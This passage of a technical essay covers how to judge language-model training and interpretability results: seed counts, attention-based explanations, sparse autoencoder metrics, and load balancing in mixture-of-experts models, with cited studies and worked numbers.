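| Time, early in one run | Whether training is working | Nothing until scores rise above chance |
| Size, with the same data, tokenizer and dense design | Usually the ranking, if the gap is large | The intended tasks, before a final choice |
| Number of experts, or k | Which model predicts general text better | Task loss and accuracy, especially on reasoning |
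| Learning rate, schedule or weight decay | Little, if fine-tuning will follow | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Time, late in one run | Little, if fine-tuning will follow | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Tokenizer or training corpus | Nothing, from the logged values | Loss per character on shared text, and the tasks |

The last row matters because the prediction problem depends on the tokenizer. The EEG model Molecule-B finished with a loss of 7.949 and Atom-L with 6.079, but each collection of recordings had its own tokenizer, so the difference doesn't show which model is better. Even on the same data, validation loss can be too noisy to separate designs, as Falke and colleagues found when they compared routing in small models.

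Fine-tuning every checkpoint would take a lot of compute. It takes less to discard the runs that have clearly failed, use task loss to narrow down the rest, and fine-tune a handful. The handful should include some earlier checkpoints and some settings with a slightly higher loss, because choosing only by pretraining loss would exclude the models that did better in these experiments. Each candidate needs its own search for a good fine-tuning learning rate.

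The number of random seeds depends on how much scores vary and how small a difference matters. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of s and the difference of interest is D, the number of runs needed for each model is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{s}{D}\right)^2$$

This gives about a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With a standard deviation of one point, a two-point difference needs about four runs per model and a one-point difference about 16. The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is very small. Three seeds, the usual number in these experiments, are enough to detect a difference like the one between the EEG checkpoints if s is below about 0.9 points, but they are rarely enough to detect a gain of half a point.

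The random seeds also have to vary at the stage of training that the claim is about. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds is enough to choose between two saved checkpoints. A claim about a setting, such as a weight decay of 0.3, applies to models not yet trained, so it needs repeated pretraining runs. When those would take too much compute, finding that the effect has the same direction at several model sizes is a reasonable substitute.

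Running more seeds doesn't reduce the error that comes from a small test set. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, so a score near 32 percent has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing two models question by question reduces this error, because both are tested on the same easy and hard problems.

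## Using attention weights and sparse autoencoder measures to explain a model

No benchmark directly measures whether an explanation of a model is correct, so researchers test what the explanation implies. For example, if a model classified a film review as negative because of one word, removing that word should change the classification. People often skip such tests and rely on attention weights or, more recently, on the training scores of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

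### Reading importance from attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. In a language model that writes text, a head compares the current token with the tokens up to that point and gives each of them a weight. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the head's output for token i is a weighted sum:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

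Here α_ij is the attention weight and v_j is a vector that the head computes from token j. Shading each word of a text by its weight appears to rank the words by importance, and many papers presented the shading as such a ranking.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks (which process text word by word) with an attention layer on top. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that changing them should change the prediction.

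They first compared the weights with the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word, and with how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order in two rankings minus the share in opposite orders. On text classification, the average τ was between 0.08 and 0.47 for gradients and between 0.05 and 0.44 for leaving words out. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance.

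Attention weights agreed much better with gradients (0.65 to 0.81) in a simpler network that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it. A large weight at "waste" then applies to a mixture of words, even though the picture highlights only one.

For the second test, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network fixed and replaced only its attention weights. In one film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste" and gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Other weights that put the attention on "was" gave the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a model detected diabetes from a patient's hospital records, where a few words were decisive.

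### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. A trained model computes its weights with parts that were trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parts and chose new weights separately for each example, which makes alternatives easy to find. The algebra supports this objection, because the prediction in a two-way classifier of this kind depends on one weighted sum. To keep the prediction the same, the new weights only have to satisfy two equations, one making them add up to one and one keeping that sum unchanged. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, and therefore 179 weights, which leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can move without affecting the prediction.

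"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several tests. The simplest was to train the model with equal attention weights on every word. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, so attention maps for those tasks can't explain much. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test gave fixed attention weights to a small model that saw each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this model too. The table gives the model's F1 scores.

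| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small model performed better with the recurrent network's weights than with those it learned itself, so the recurrent network's weights contained information about the words. The last row comes from a complete network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to copy the original's predictions while attending to different words. With that network's weights, the small model performed much worse on three of the four tasks.

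But the adversarial network also supports part of the original criticism. On all four tasks, a version of it predicted about as accurately as the original model, but with clearly different attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer. Their results show that attention weights can pick out words that are useful for a task, but not that the model depended on those words in the way a heat map suggests.

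### What the weight carries

An attention head sums vectors scaled by their attention weights, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector, ‖α_ij v_j‖, with v_j taken after the head's output matrix. The pruning score REAP likewise multiplies a routing weight by a norm.

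The correction changed the interpretation of a well-known finding about BERT, an earlier language model. BERT's heads often give large weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, which made the token seem important. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these large weights usually went with short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. A head that attends to the separator therefore usually takes very little information from it.

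Length still ignores direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of the output each token supplies along the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot (\alpha_{ij} v_j)}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

These contributions add up to one, and a token that opposes the output has a negative contribution. In the following example, the three weighted vectors add up to an output of (1, 0).

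| Token | Attention weight | Vector | Weighted vector | Its length | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 2) | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | (1, −6) | (0.1, −0.6) | 0.61 | 0.1 |

Token A ranks first by attention weight, last by length and second by contribution. Most of C's vector cancels part of B's, so C contributes little to the final direction. Removing C would still change the output from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.6), and whether that matters depends on the later layers.

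Cunningham and Muça Cirone compared the measures by setting the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero in four language models and recording how much perplexity rose. A better measure should cause a larger rise. They also removed the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little harm. Raw attention did worst. Including vector length helped, and including direction helped most. The main test excluded tokens that resembled the first token in the sequence, so it mostly compares how well the measures rank ordinary words.

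The first token is a special case because many heads give it a large share of their attention. A high attention weight exaggerates what this token adds to the output, but shrinking its vector to zero in Llama-3.1-8B still raised perplexity. Researchers had taken the token for a harmless place to put unneeded attention because its vector is short and tends to point slightly away from the others. Cunningham and Muça Cirone suggest that it cancels the combined effect of many small weights on uninformative tokens.

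### Calibrating attention against removals

Recent work mostly treats raw attention weights as a clue that needs testing. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) concludes that they are insufficient evidence of causal importance. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example in which they were uninformative. It compares a model's attention when it obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with its attention when it failed. In the cases where most failures occurred, the mention of the forbidden word received an average weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. These are averages over many heads, so a few heads could still have behaved differently.

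That possibility is the basis of a method in Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. Instead of averaging the heads, they give each head its own coefficient and score a source passage s by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where a is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to the passage. To learn the coefficients θ, they hide random parts of the input, measure how the probability of the model's response changes, and fit the scores to predict those changes. With 2,000 examples and 32 removals for each, training takes about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. Afterward, scoring a new response requires no removals.

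On new examples, the method predicted the effects of removals about as well as methods that perform many removals for each response. It also worked for Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average over heads did badly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that reasons about images. It uses attention from every layer and head to predict the effect of blocking part of an image.

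Attention weights can support a good estimate of what a model relied on if someone has fitted them to the effects of real removals in that model. The fitted coefficients apply only to that model and to the kind of removal used to fit them.

### How an SAE can improve its loss and lose a concept

SAEs address a different question: which concepts a model represents in its activations. An SAE expands an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector:

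$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favors using few features. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features or whether they match the model's own concepts.

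The sparsity penalty can favor features that don't match the model's concepts. Suppose a model represents "color" and "red" as perpendicular directions of length one, and its activation for a red object is their sum. An SAE with a separate feature for each concept would set both to 1. If the penalty is λ times the sum of the feature values, that comes to 2λ. The SAE could instead learn one feature for red objects that points in the combined direction. SAE training usually fixes the length of each feature's direction at one, so this feature would need a value of √2, and the penalty would be only about 1.41λ. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the second has a lower loss, but its "color" feature is active for blue and green objects and inactive for red ones. Researchers call this feature absorption.

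### Loss recovered

Reconstruction error is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers often insert the reconstruction into the language model and see how well it still predicts text. The usual score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_0 - H^*}{H_0 - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

where H_orig is the model's normal cross-entropy, H* is its cross-entropy with the reconstruction, and H_0 is its cross-entropy when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.0, 2.2 and 10.0, the SAE has recovered 7.8 of 8.0, or 97.5 percent. That looks nearly perfect, but an increase of 0.2 is larger than many of the gaps that separate competing language models. The score is high mainly because replacing the activation with zeros is so destructive. If zeros had raised the cross-entropy only to 4.0, the same SAE would have scored 90 percent.

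Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that their largest sparse autoencoder, with 16 million features, recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's loss. Yet with the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

They also point out that perfect reconstruction doesn't require meaningful features. An infinitely large SAE could assign a separate feature to every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation without error using a single feature, but would reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

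### Where the rankings change

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on eight measures. One is loss recovered, and the others test the features more directly. For example, one checks whether a single feature identifies a known concept, and another checks whether deleting a few features removes the bias of a classifier that has learned to judge people's professions partly from their gender.

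The main results are for SAEs with about 65,000 features, trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. With fewer than 100 features active per token, BatchTopK had the best reconstruction, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and the original ReLU design. BatchTopK keeps a fixed average number of features per token. Matryoshka SAEs contain several nested sets of features, each of which has to reconstruct the activation on its own. This makes the smaller sets more likely to keep broad concepts such as "color" intact.

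| Comparison | Better reconstruction | Better on other measures |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and Matryoshka, 40 to 200 active features | BatchTopK, most clearly below 100 | Matryoshka, which led on five of the eight measures |
| Gated and P-anneal | Gated | P-anneal, on absorption |
| ReLU and the rest, over 200 active features | The rest | ReLU, on identifying a concept with one feature |
| Large and small SAEs | Large | Small, on absorption and bias removal, for most designs |

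A developer who chose an SAE by reconstruction would not have chosen Matryoshka, which did best at separating concepts. But Matryoshka's advantage often disappeared above 200 active features, and it didn't appear on the bias-removal test in Pythia-160M, a much smaller language model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Pythia represents the tested concepts too weakly, in which case a poor score may reflect the language model more than the SAE.

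Most designs scored similarly on the single-feature test, and the tests that need labeled concepts cover only a small part of what a model represents. The results are good evidence that choosing a design by reconstruction can lead to the wrong choice, but they don't show that one design is best for every purpose.

### Interpretable features and steering

Researchers also want to use features to control a model. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. Adding a "cake" feature, for example, might make the model write about cake. It seems reasonable to expect that features people can understand would also steer well.

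Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs covering three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels. For the interpretability score, a language model described each feature and then predicted which passages would activate it. For the steering score, a language model judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

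Kendall's τ between the sparse autoencoders' (SAEs') interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. In about 65 percent of pairs, the more interpretable SAE also steered better. The association was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54 with about 50 active features. With about 520 active features, τ was −0.22. Each sparsity level had only 15 SAEs, so of these two values, only 0.54 is clearly different from zero. The average τ over the six levels was 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The interpretability score is therefore not much help in choosing between SAEs of the same sparsity.

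Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about the next token, which raised the average steering score on Gemma-2-2B from 0.133 to 0.328. The correlation (τ) between interpretability and the percentage gain from this selection was −0.07. They conclude that interpretability and usefulness are even less closely related for the features that steer best.

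The measurement doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200 percent, while one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains only 100 percent but steers better. More interpretable SAEs tended to start higher, which would lower their percentage gains. A better test would correlate interpretability with the final steering scores.

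The interpretability score can also be high for a wrong description. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every use of "stop". A test that uses random passages as negative examples could miss the same error, because few of those passages contain "stop".

### A network that has learned nothing

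*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of two image networks, BiomedParse and DINOv3, for 909,873 CT and MRI images. As a control, it also trained SAEs on an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Each network had 32 SAE configurations.

They measured reconstruction by R², the share of variation in the network's output that the SAE reproduces. To test usefulness, they used the SAE features to classify anatomy and measured the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

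| Network | SAE reconstruction (R²) | AUC from the full output | AUC from SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890 to 0.941 | 0.907 | About 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3 | 0.649 to 0.841 | 0.912 | About 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587 to 0.915 | | 0.606 to 0.651 |

The best SAE on the random network had a higher R² than any SAE on DINOv3, but its features were far less useful. It accurately reconstructed a representation that contained little usable information about anatomy. R² measures only how accurate the reconstruction is, not whether the representation contains anything worth interpreting.

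Wesp and colleagues report that the best SAE features recovered 90.2 percent of BiomedParse's AUC and 93.0 percent of DINOv3's. These percentages have the same weakness as loss recovered, because random guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5, would score 55 percent. Counting only AUC above 0.5, the features recovered about 78 and 84 percent.

A score for how consistently each feature matched particular organs distinguished the trained network from the random one less clearly than the AUC did. The score ranged from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network and from 0.036 to 0.394 for the trained BiomedParse, so some SAEs on the trained network scored no higher than SAEs on random weights.

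### What reconstruction is still good for

The best argument for measuring reconstruction is that features can't fully explain a model if they leave out much of what it computes. Karvonen and colleagues call the balance of sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error predicted the language model's loss well when they changed only the SAE's size and held sparsity fixed. Reconstruction is therefore a sensible way to reject a bad training run or compare different sizes of the same SAE design.

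How accurately an SAE must reconstruct a network's output depends on its purpose. DINOv3's SAEs lost more of the network's output than BiomedParse's did, but at their best they kept more of the information needed for the anatomy tasks. A minimum R² set without considering the task could have excluded them.

After an SAE passes a reconstruction test, researchers should train the same SAE on a baseline network with the same architecture but random weights, and report both results. For BiomedParse, the best R² was only 0.026 higher for the trained network than for the random one, while the best AUC was about 0.17 higher. Any measure that is nearly the same for both networks is poor evidence of what the trained network has learned.

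The features also need testing on a task with known answers, such as identifying labeled concepts that played no part in choosing the SAE. A classifier that uses the model's original activations is a useful comparison, because Karvonen and colleagues found that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of their tasks. If that classifier can't find the concept either, the failure doesn't count against the SAE.

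The last check is a causal test, in which a researcher changes the feature and measures both the intended effect and the side effects. One SAEBench test changes the features for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks whether the model still says the local language is French. Changing other features that are equally active shows how much disruption any edit of that size would cause.

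The equivalent test for attention is to remove a token or redirect the weights and see whether the answer changes as the explanation predicts. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) first confirmed that its intervention had moved 16 to 24 percent of the attention, and only then examined the model's behavior. Without that step, an unchanged answer could mean that the intervention had not moved the attention.

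## Correcting how load is balanced

Before correcting an uneven load, it is worth checking whether the imbalance does harm. If it does, an engineer can change how strongly training balances the load, how much text the load is counted over, and whether the correction is made through the loss or outside it.

### Whether to balance at all

In the 2024 OLMoE comparison, training without the load-balancing loss (LBL) made the model's predictions worse and left most of the experts in one layer almost unused. This is good evidence for balancing a model trained from scratch, but imbalance doesn't always make predictions worse.

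Hou and Yurtsever (2026), in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, trained OLMoE-style models on books for 16,500 steps and then on computer code for another 16,500. Each layer had 64 experts, with eight running per token. In a model trained without balancing, 45 percent of the experts were receiving less than a quarter of an even share of tokens by the end. That model's perplexity was 3.30, compared with 3.29 for models trained with the LBL. The unbalanced result comes from a single run of only about a billion tokens, whereas the gap in the OLMoE comparison appeared after a few billion. Code alone may also need fewer experts than mixed text.

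Uneven load can slow computation even when it doesn't harm predictions. In the unbalanced model, the busiest expert in an average layer processed nearly 90 percent of the tokens, compared with 12.5 percent under perfect balance. If each expert has its own processor, the other processors are idle for most of the time that layer takes to run.

### Choosing the coefficient

Hou and Yurtsever repeated the experiment with load-balancing loss coefficients from 0.00001 to 0.1. The load was most even at 0.1, but perplexity was lowest at 0.0001.

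| LBL coefficient | Experts below 1% of their even share | Experts below 25% of their even share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 15.1% | 44.7% |
| 0.0001 (lowest perplexity) | 16.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.001 | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| 0.1 (most even load) | 0% | 0% |

The balancing coefficient that gave the lowest perplexity left about as many experts starved as no balancing did. Hou and Yurtsever chose 0.01, which brought nearly every expert into use, because perplexity rose only mildly over the whole range of coefficients. Choosing by perplexity alone would be risky after such a short run, because experts that make little difference over a billion tokens may matter later.

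A coefficient of 0.01 isn't a safe default in every codebase, because some, such as the one used for the Olmo-core run, sum the load-balancing loss (LBL) over the layers instead of averaging it.

*Slicing and Dicing* compared coefficients of 0.01 and 0.0001, each with and without the bias correction described below, across many model designs. No setting was clearly best with up to 128 experts. With more experts, adding the bias correction made the models worse. The paper is inconsistent about which setting was worst. In the main text it is the weakest balancing (0.0001 without the bias), but in the caption to one set of results it is the strongest (0.01 with the bias).

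The trouble with using many experts may come from the size of the bias steps, which was 0.001 throughout. If a router's probabilities add up to one, their average over 1,024 experts is also about 0.001, so a single step can move an expert past many others. Hou and Yurtsever found that their bias method needed a step size about three times smaller each time the number of experts doubled, although they tested only three sizes.

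*Slicing and Dicing* found that these settings, within a reasonable range, mattered much less than the number and size of the experts. A developer with limited compute can therefore test a few coefficients, each ten times the last, without a finer search.

### Counting the load over more text

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs one per token. It has learned to send code to the first expert, law to the second, chemistry to the third and poetry to the fourth, each with a probability close to 1. A batch contains one sequence of each kind, all of the same length. Over the whole batch, every expert has a load and a mean probability of 1/4, so the LBL is

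$$4 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 1$$

If the software calculates the LBL for the code sequence alone, expert 1 has a load and a mean probability of 1, and the others have 0 for both. The LBL is then 4, the same as for complete collapse, and the other three sequences also give 4. Training can lower this penalty by spreading each sequence over all four experts, which would undo their specialization. The same conflict between balance and purity appeared in the Routing Testbed.

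Large training runs divide each batch into micro-batches, the few sequences that one processor handles at a time. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, point out that most open training software calculated the LBL within each micro-batch and averaged the results, which came close to balancing every sequence separately. Their remedy is to combine the expert counts from all the processors first. Each of the M processors then multiplies the shared load by its own mean probabilities:

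$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\, P_i^{(m)} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar f_i\, \bar P_i$$

The right-hand side is the LBL of the whole batch, so the processors need to exchange only N counts per layer. If there are too few processors to handle the batch at once, the software keeps a running total of the counts until the next parameter update.

The table compares narrow and wide counting in three models. Perplexity is an average over several kinds of held-out text.

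| Model and training | Sequences counted together | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion parameters, 120 billion tokens | 4 | 8.167 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| | 512 | 8.038 | 43.5% | 15.3% |
| 15 billion, 400 billion tokens | 16 | 5.778 | 60.0% | 48.1% |
| | 512 | 5.603 | 60.8% | 54.3% |
| 43 billion, 120 billion tokens | 8 | 5.862 | 55.0% | 42.1% |
| | 128, with a running total | 5.779 | 57.3% | 46.3% |

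Wide counting was better on every measure. The GSM8K gains are the least certain, because in another set of runs the score dropped from 28.8 percent with 128 sequences to 25.4 percent with 512, even though perplexity kept falling.

A wider count also covers more tokens, which might help by making the load estimate less noisy. To test this, Qiu and colleagues calculated the load from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity in the smallest model was 8.041, almost the same as with the full batch, so the benefit came from the variety of the text. Weakening the penalty helped much less than widening the count. With the load counted over four sequences, cutting the coefficient from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and a coefficient of 0.001 did no better.

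Widening the count helps most when done from the start of training. In a run of 100,000 steps, widening it at step 10,000 gave about half the improvement of using the wide count throughout. The logged LBL dropped quickly after the switch, but it can drop without any change in routing, as the four-sequence example shows. LBL values are therefore not comparable between runs that count over different amounts of text.

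Wide counting slows training because the load within each micro-batch can be less even. It slowed the largest model by 5.8 percent, from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds per step. Qiu and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 2.6 percent by adding a second LBL over the micro-batch, with 1 percent of the main one's weight. Perplexity rose from 5.779 to 5.795, still below the 5.862 of narrow counting. These models processed every token. The Routing Testbed found that narrow counting could work better in systems that drop tokens when an expert is full.

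### Moving the correction out of the gradient

The LBL and cross-entropy both change the router's weights, and their updates can conflict. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the LBL with a bias added to each expert's score. In the following example, the router sends each token to two of three experts, and each batch has 300 tokens.

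1. The biases start at zero. The router makes 600 assignments, so an even share is 200. Suppose the experts receive 290, 200 and 110.
2. After the batch, the training program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a fixed step u and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. If c_i is the number of tokens that expert i received and c̄ is the even share, the rule is

$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

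3. With u = 0.001, the biases become −0.001, 0 and 0.001. A token in the next batch has router scores of 0.5000, 0.7000 and 0.4985. Without the biases, it would go to experts 1 and 2. With them, the scores for selection are 0.4990, 0.7000 and 0.4995, so it goes to experts 2 and 3.
4. The layer calculates the gate weights from the original scores, 0.7000 and 0.4985. Normalized, they are 0.584 and 0.416.

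The bias receives no gradient, but it still influences what the experts learn, since it changes which tokens they train on.

In the original results, the bias appeared clearly better than the LBL. Perplexity was 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with the LBL in a one-billion-parameter model, and 7.92 and 7.97 in a three-billion-parameter model. MaxVio, the busiest expert's excess over its even share, was 0.04 in both models with the bias, compared with 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one with the LBL.

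But Wang and colleagues defined the LBL over a single sequence and updated the biases from the load of a whole batch, so the two methods also differed in scope. Qiu and colleagues later varied the scope for both methods in their smallest model, and the table gives the resulting perplexities.

| Sequences counted together | LBL | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.167 | 8.521 |
| 512 | 8.038 | 8.080 |

The bias did worse than the LBL at both scopes, and both methods improved at the wider scope. Much of the bias's original advantage therefore probably came from scope. The comparison isn't exact, because the LBL models used a softmax router and the bias models used a sigmoid router, which scores each expert separately.

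A later comparison also favored the bias. Han and Zhong (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, trained 216 models with one billion parameters to tune four balancing methods. The best validation loss was 3.654 with the original bias rule and 3.690 with the LBL, although the LBL balanced the load more evenly. They calculated the LBL in the same way as Wang and colleagues, so this result doesn't show which method is better when both use the same scope. The models also trained on about 26 billion tokens from WikiText-103, repeating this small corpus roughly 200 times.

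Developers have not settled on one method. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reviews recent open models and lists GLM-5.3 as using both a bias and a balancing loss, MiMo-V2.6 as using only a bias, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as using only a loss.

### Balancing as feedback control

Hou and Yurtsever compare these methods to the controllers that engineers use to hold a machine at a set speed or temperature. If L_i is the number of tokens that expert i receives and r is its even share, the error is

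$$e_i = \frac{r - L_i}{r}$$

The error is 1 for an unused expert, 0 for one with an even share and negative for an overloaded one.

The load-balancing loss (LBL) behaves much like a proportional controller, which makes corrections in proportion to the current error. If cross-entropy consistently favors an uneven load, the router settles where the two gradients cancel, leaving some imbalance. A larger LBL coefficient shrinks that imbalance but can't remove it, because the LBL's gradient is zero once the load is even.

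An integral controller adds up past errors, so its correction keeps growing for as long as the error lasts. The bias of Wang and colleagues works like this, except that it adds up only the signs. An expert that is 1 percent short of tokens and an expert that receives none both gain 0.001 per step. Hou and Yurtsever's integral balancer also takes the size of the error into account:

$$b_i(t) = K_I \sum_{\tau=0}^{t} e_i(\tau)$$

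With K_I = 0.0001, an unused expert's bias rises by 0.0001 per step, and the bias of an expert 1 percent short of its target load rises by a hundredth of that. If the unused expert's score is 0.03 too low for selection, the bias closes the gap in about 300 steps. A proportional bias of 0.01 times the error would stay at 0.01 and never close it. Adding up errors over many steps also cancels much of the random variation in load between batches.

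In the books-to-code experiment, the integral balancer had the most even load both before and after the switch. With 64 experts, its final MaxVio was 0.40, compared with 0.80 for the sign-based bias and 1.27 for the LBL. The ranking was the same for all three expert counts and all three starting mixtures. But perplexity was nearly identical for all the methods, so the better balance didn't improve predictions.

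Other work supports using the size of the error. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) replaced the sign-based rule with one based on relative error after the sign-based rule failed to keep the load even. Wang and colleagues tried a similar rule in 2024. It lowered MaxVio from 0.044 to between 0.028 and 0.040 but slightly raised perplexity, so they kept the sign-based rule. *ID Balancing* (2026) adds a term for how fast the error is changing. Such a term made balance worse at every strength Hou and Yurtsever tested, but the one in *ID Balancing* is active only under certain conditions.

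A bias method overshoots when its steps are too large. At the largest settings Hou and Yurtsever tried, MaxVio came close to its maximum of 7, at which a single expert receives every token. But no expert was starved over a window of 2,000 steps, because the overload kept moving from one expert to another. This problem would not have shown up in a log of average loads, so the log also needs the load at individual steps.

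### Adapting a trained model to one subject

In another experiment, Hou and Yurtsever trained the released OLMoE model further on code. The table shows how well it learned the code and how much it forgot. Before this training, its perplexity was 2.40 on code and 5.46 on text like its earlier training data, and it scored 55 percent on MMLU.

| Balancing method | MaxVio | Perplexity on code | Perplexity on earlier text | MMLU |
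|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.83 | 2.19 | 7.23 | 50% |
| LBL, coefficient 0.01 | 4.43 | 2.19 | 7.21 | 49% |
| LBL, coefficient 0.4 | 0.95 | 2.25 | 7.60 | 46% |
| Sign-based bias | 1.01 | 2.19 | 7.36 | 46% |
| Integral balancer | 0.90 | 2.19 | 7.39 | 46% |

Among the three methods that achieved good balance, the two biases gave lower perplexity than the LBL on both kinds of text. But the models trained with these methods all forgot more than the model with no balancing. After five times as much training on code, perplexity on the earlier text was about 8.2 with either bias and 7.5 without balancing. Each result comes from one run, although the pattern held in a second set of runs that began with more general training.

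Hou and Yurtsever suggest that balancing forces code onto experts that specialize in other subjects and overwrites what they had learned. They didn't test this directly, but it fits the four-sequence example. When the whole corpus is code, every batch covers one subject, so counting over more sequences can't help. Routing also became less specialized. A measure of how much the choice of expert reveals about the subject fell from 0.141 to 0.074 with either bias, but stayed at 0.145 in models trained further on a general mixture instead.

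The main reason for strong balancing during a short adaptation to one subject is hardware speed. A developer who cares more about keeping the model's earlier abilities should at least compare strong balancing with weak balancing.

### What the theory guarantees

Han and Zhong proved that, under certain conditions, the sign-based bias brings every expert's load to within N − 1 tokens of an even share and keeps it there. The proof treats the router scores as fixed, so an update can move a token only from one expert to another with a lighter load, and only if the token's biased scores for the two experts were less than 2u apart. If u is small enough, no two tokens can make the same move in one update, so an expert exchanges at most one token with each of the N − 1 others. In their experiments, an even share was about 24,600 tokens and N − 1 was 63, so the remaining imbalance would be negligible.

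However, the usual step size is far too large for this guarantee to apply. The proof requires u to be less than half the smallest gap between any two tokens' score differences, where a token's score difference is its score for one expert minus its score for another. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the differences lie between −1 and 1. In a batch of about 262,000 tokens, at least two differences must be within 0.0000076 of each other, so u would have to be below 0.0000038. The usual value of 0.001 is more than 250 times larger. With a step as small as the proof requires, two biases would need over 13,000 updates to move 0.1 apart.

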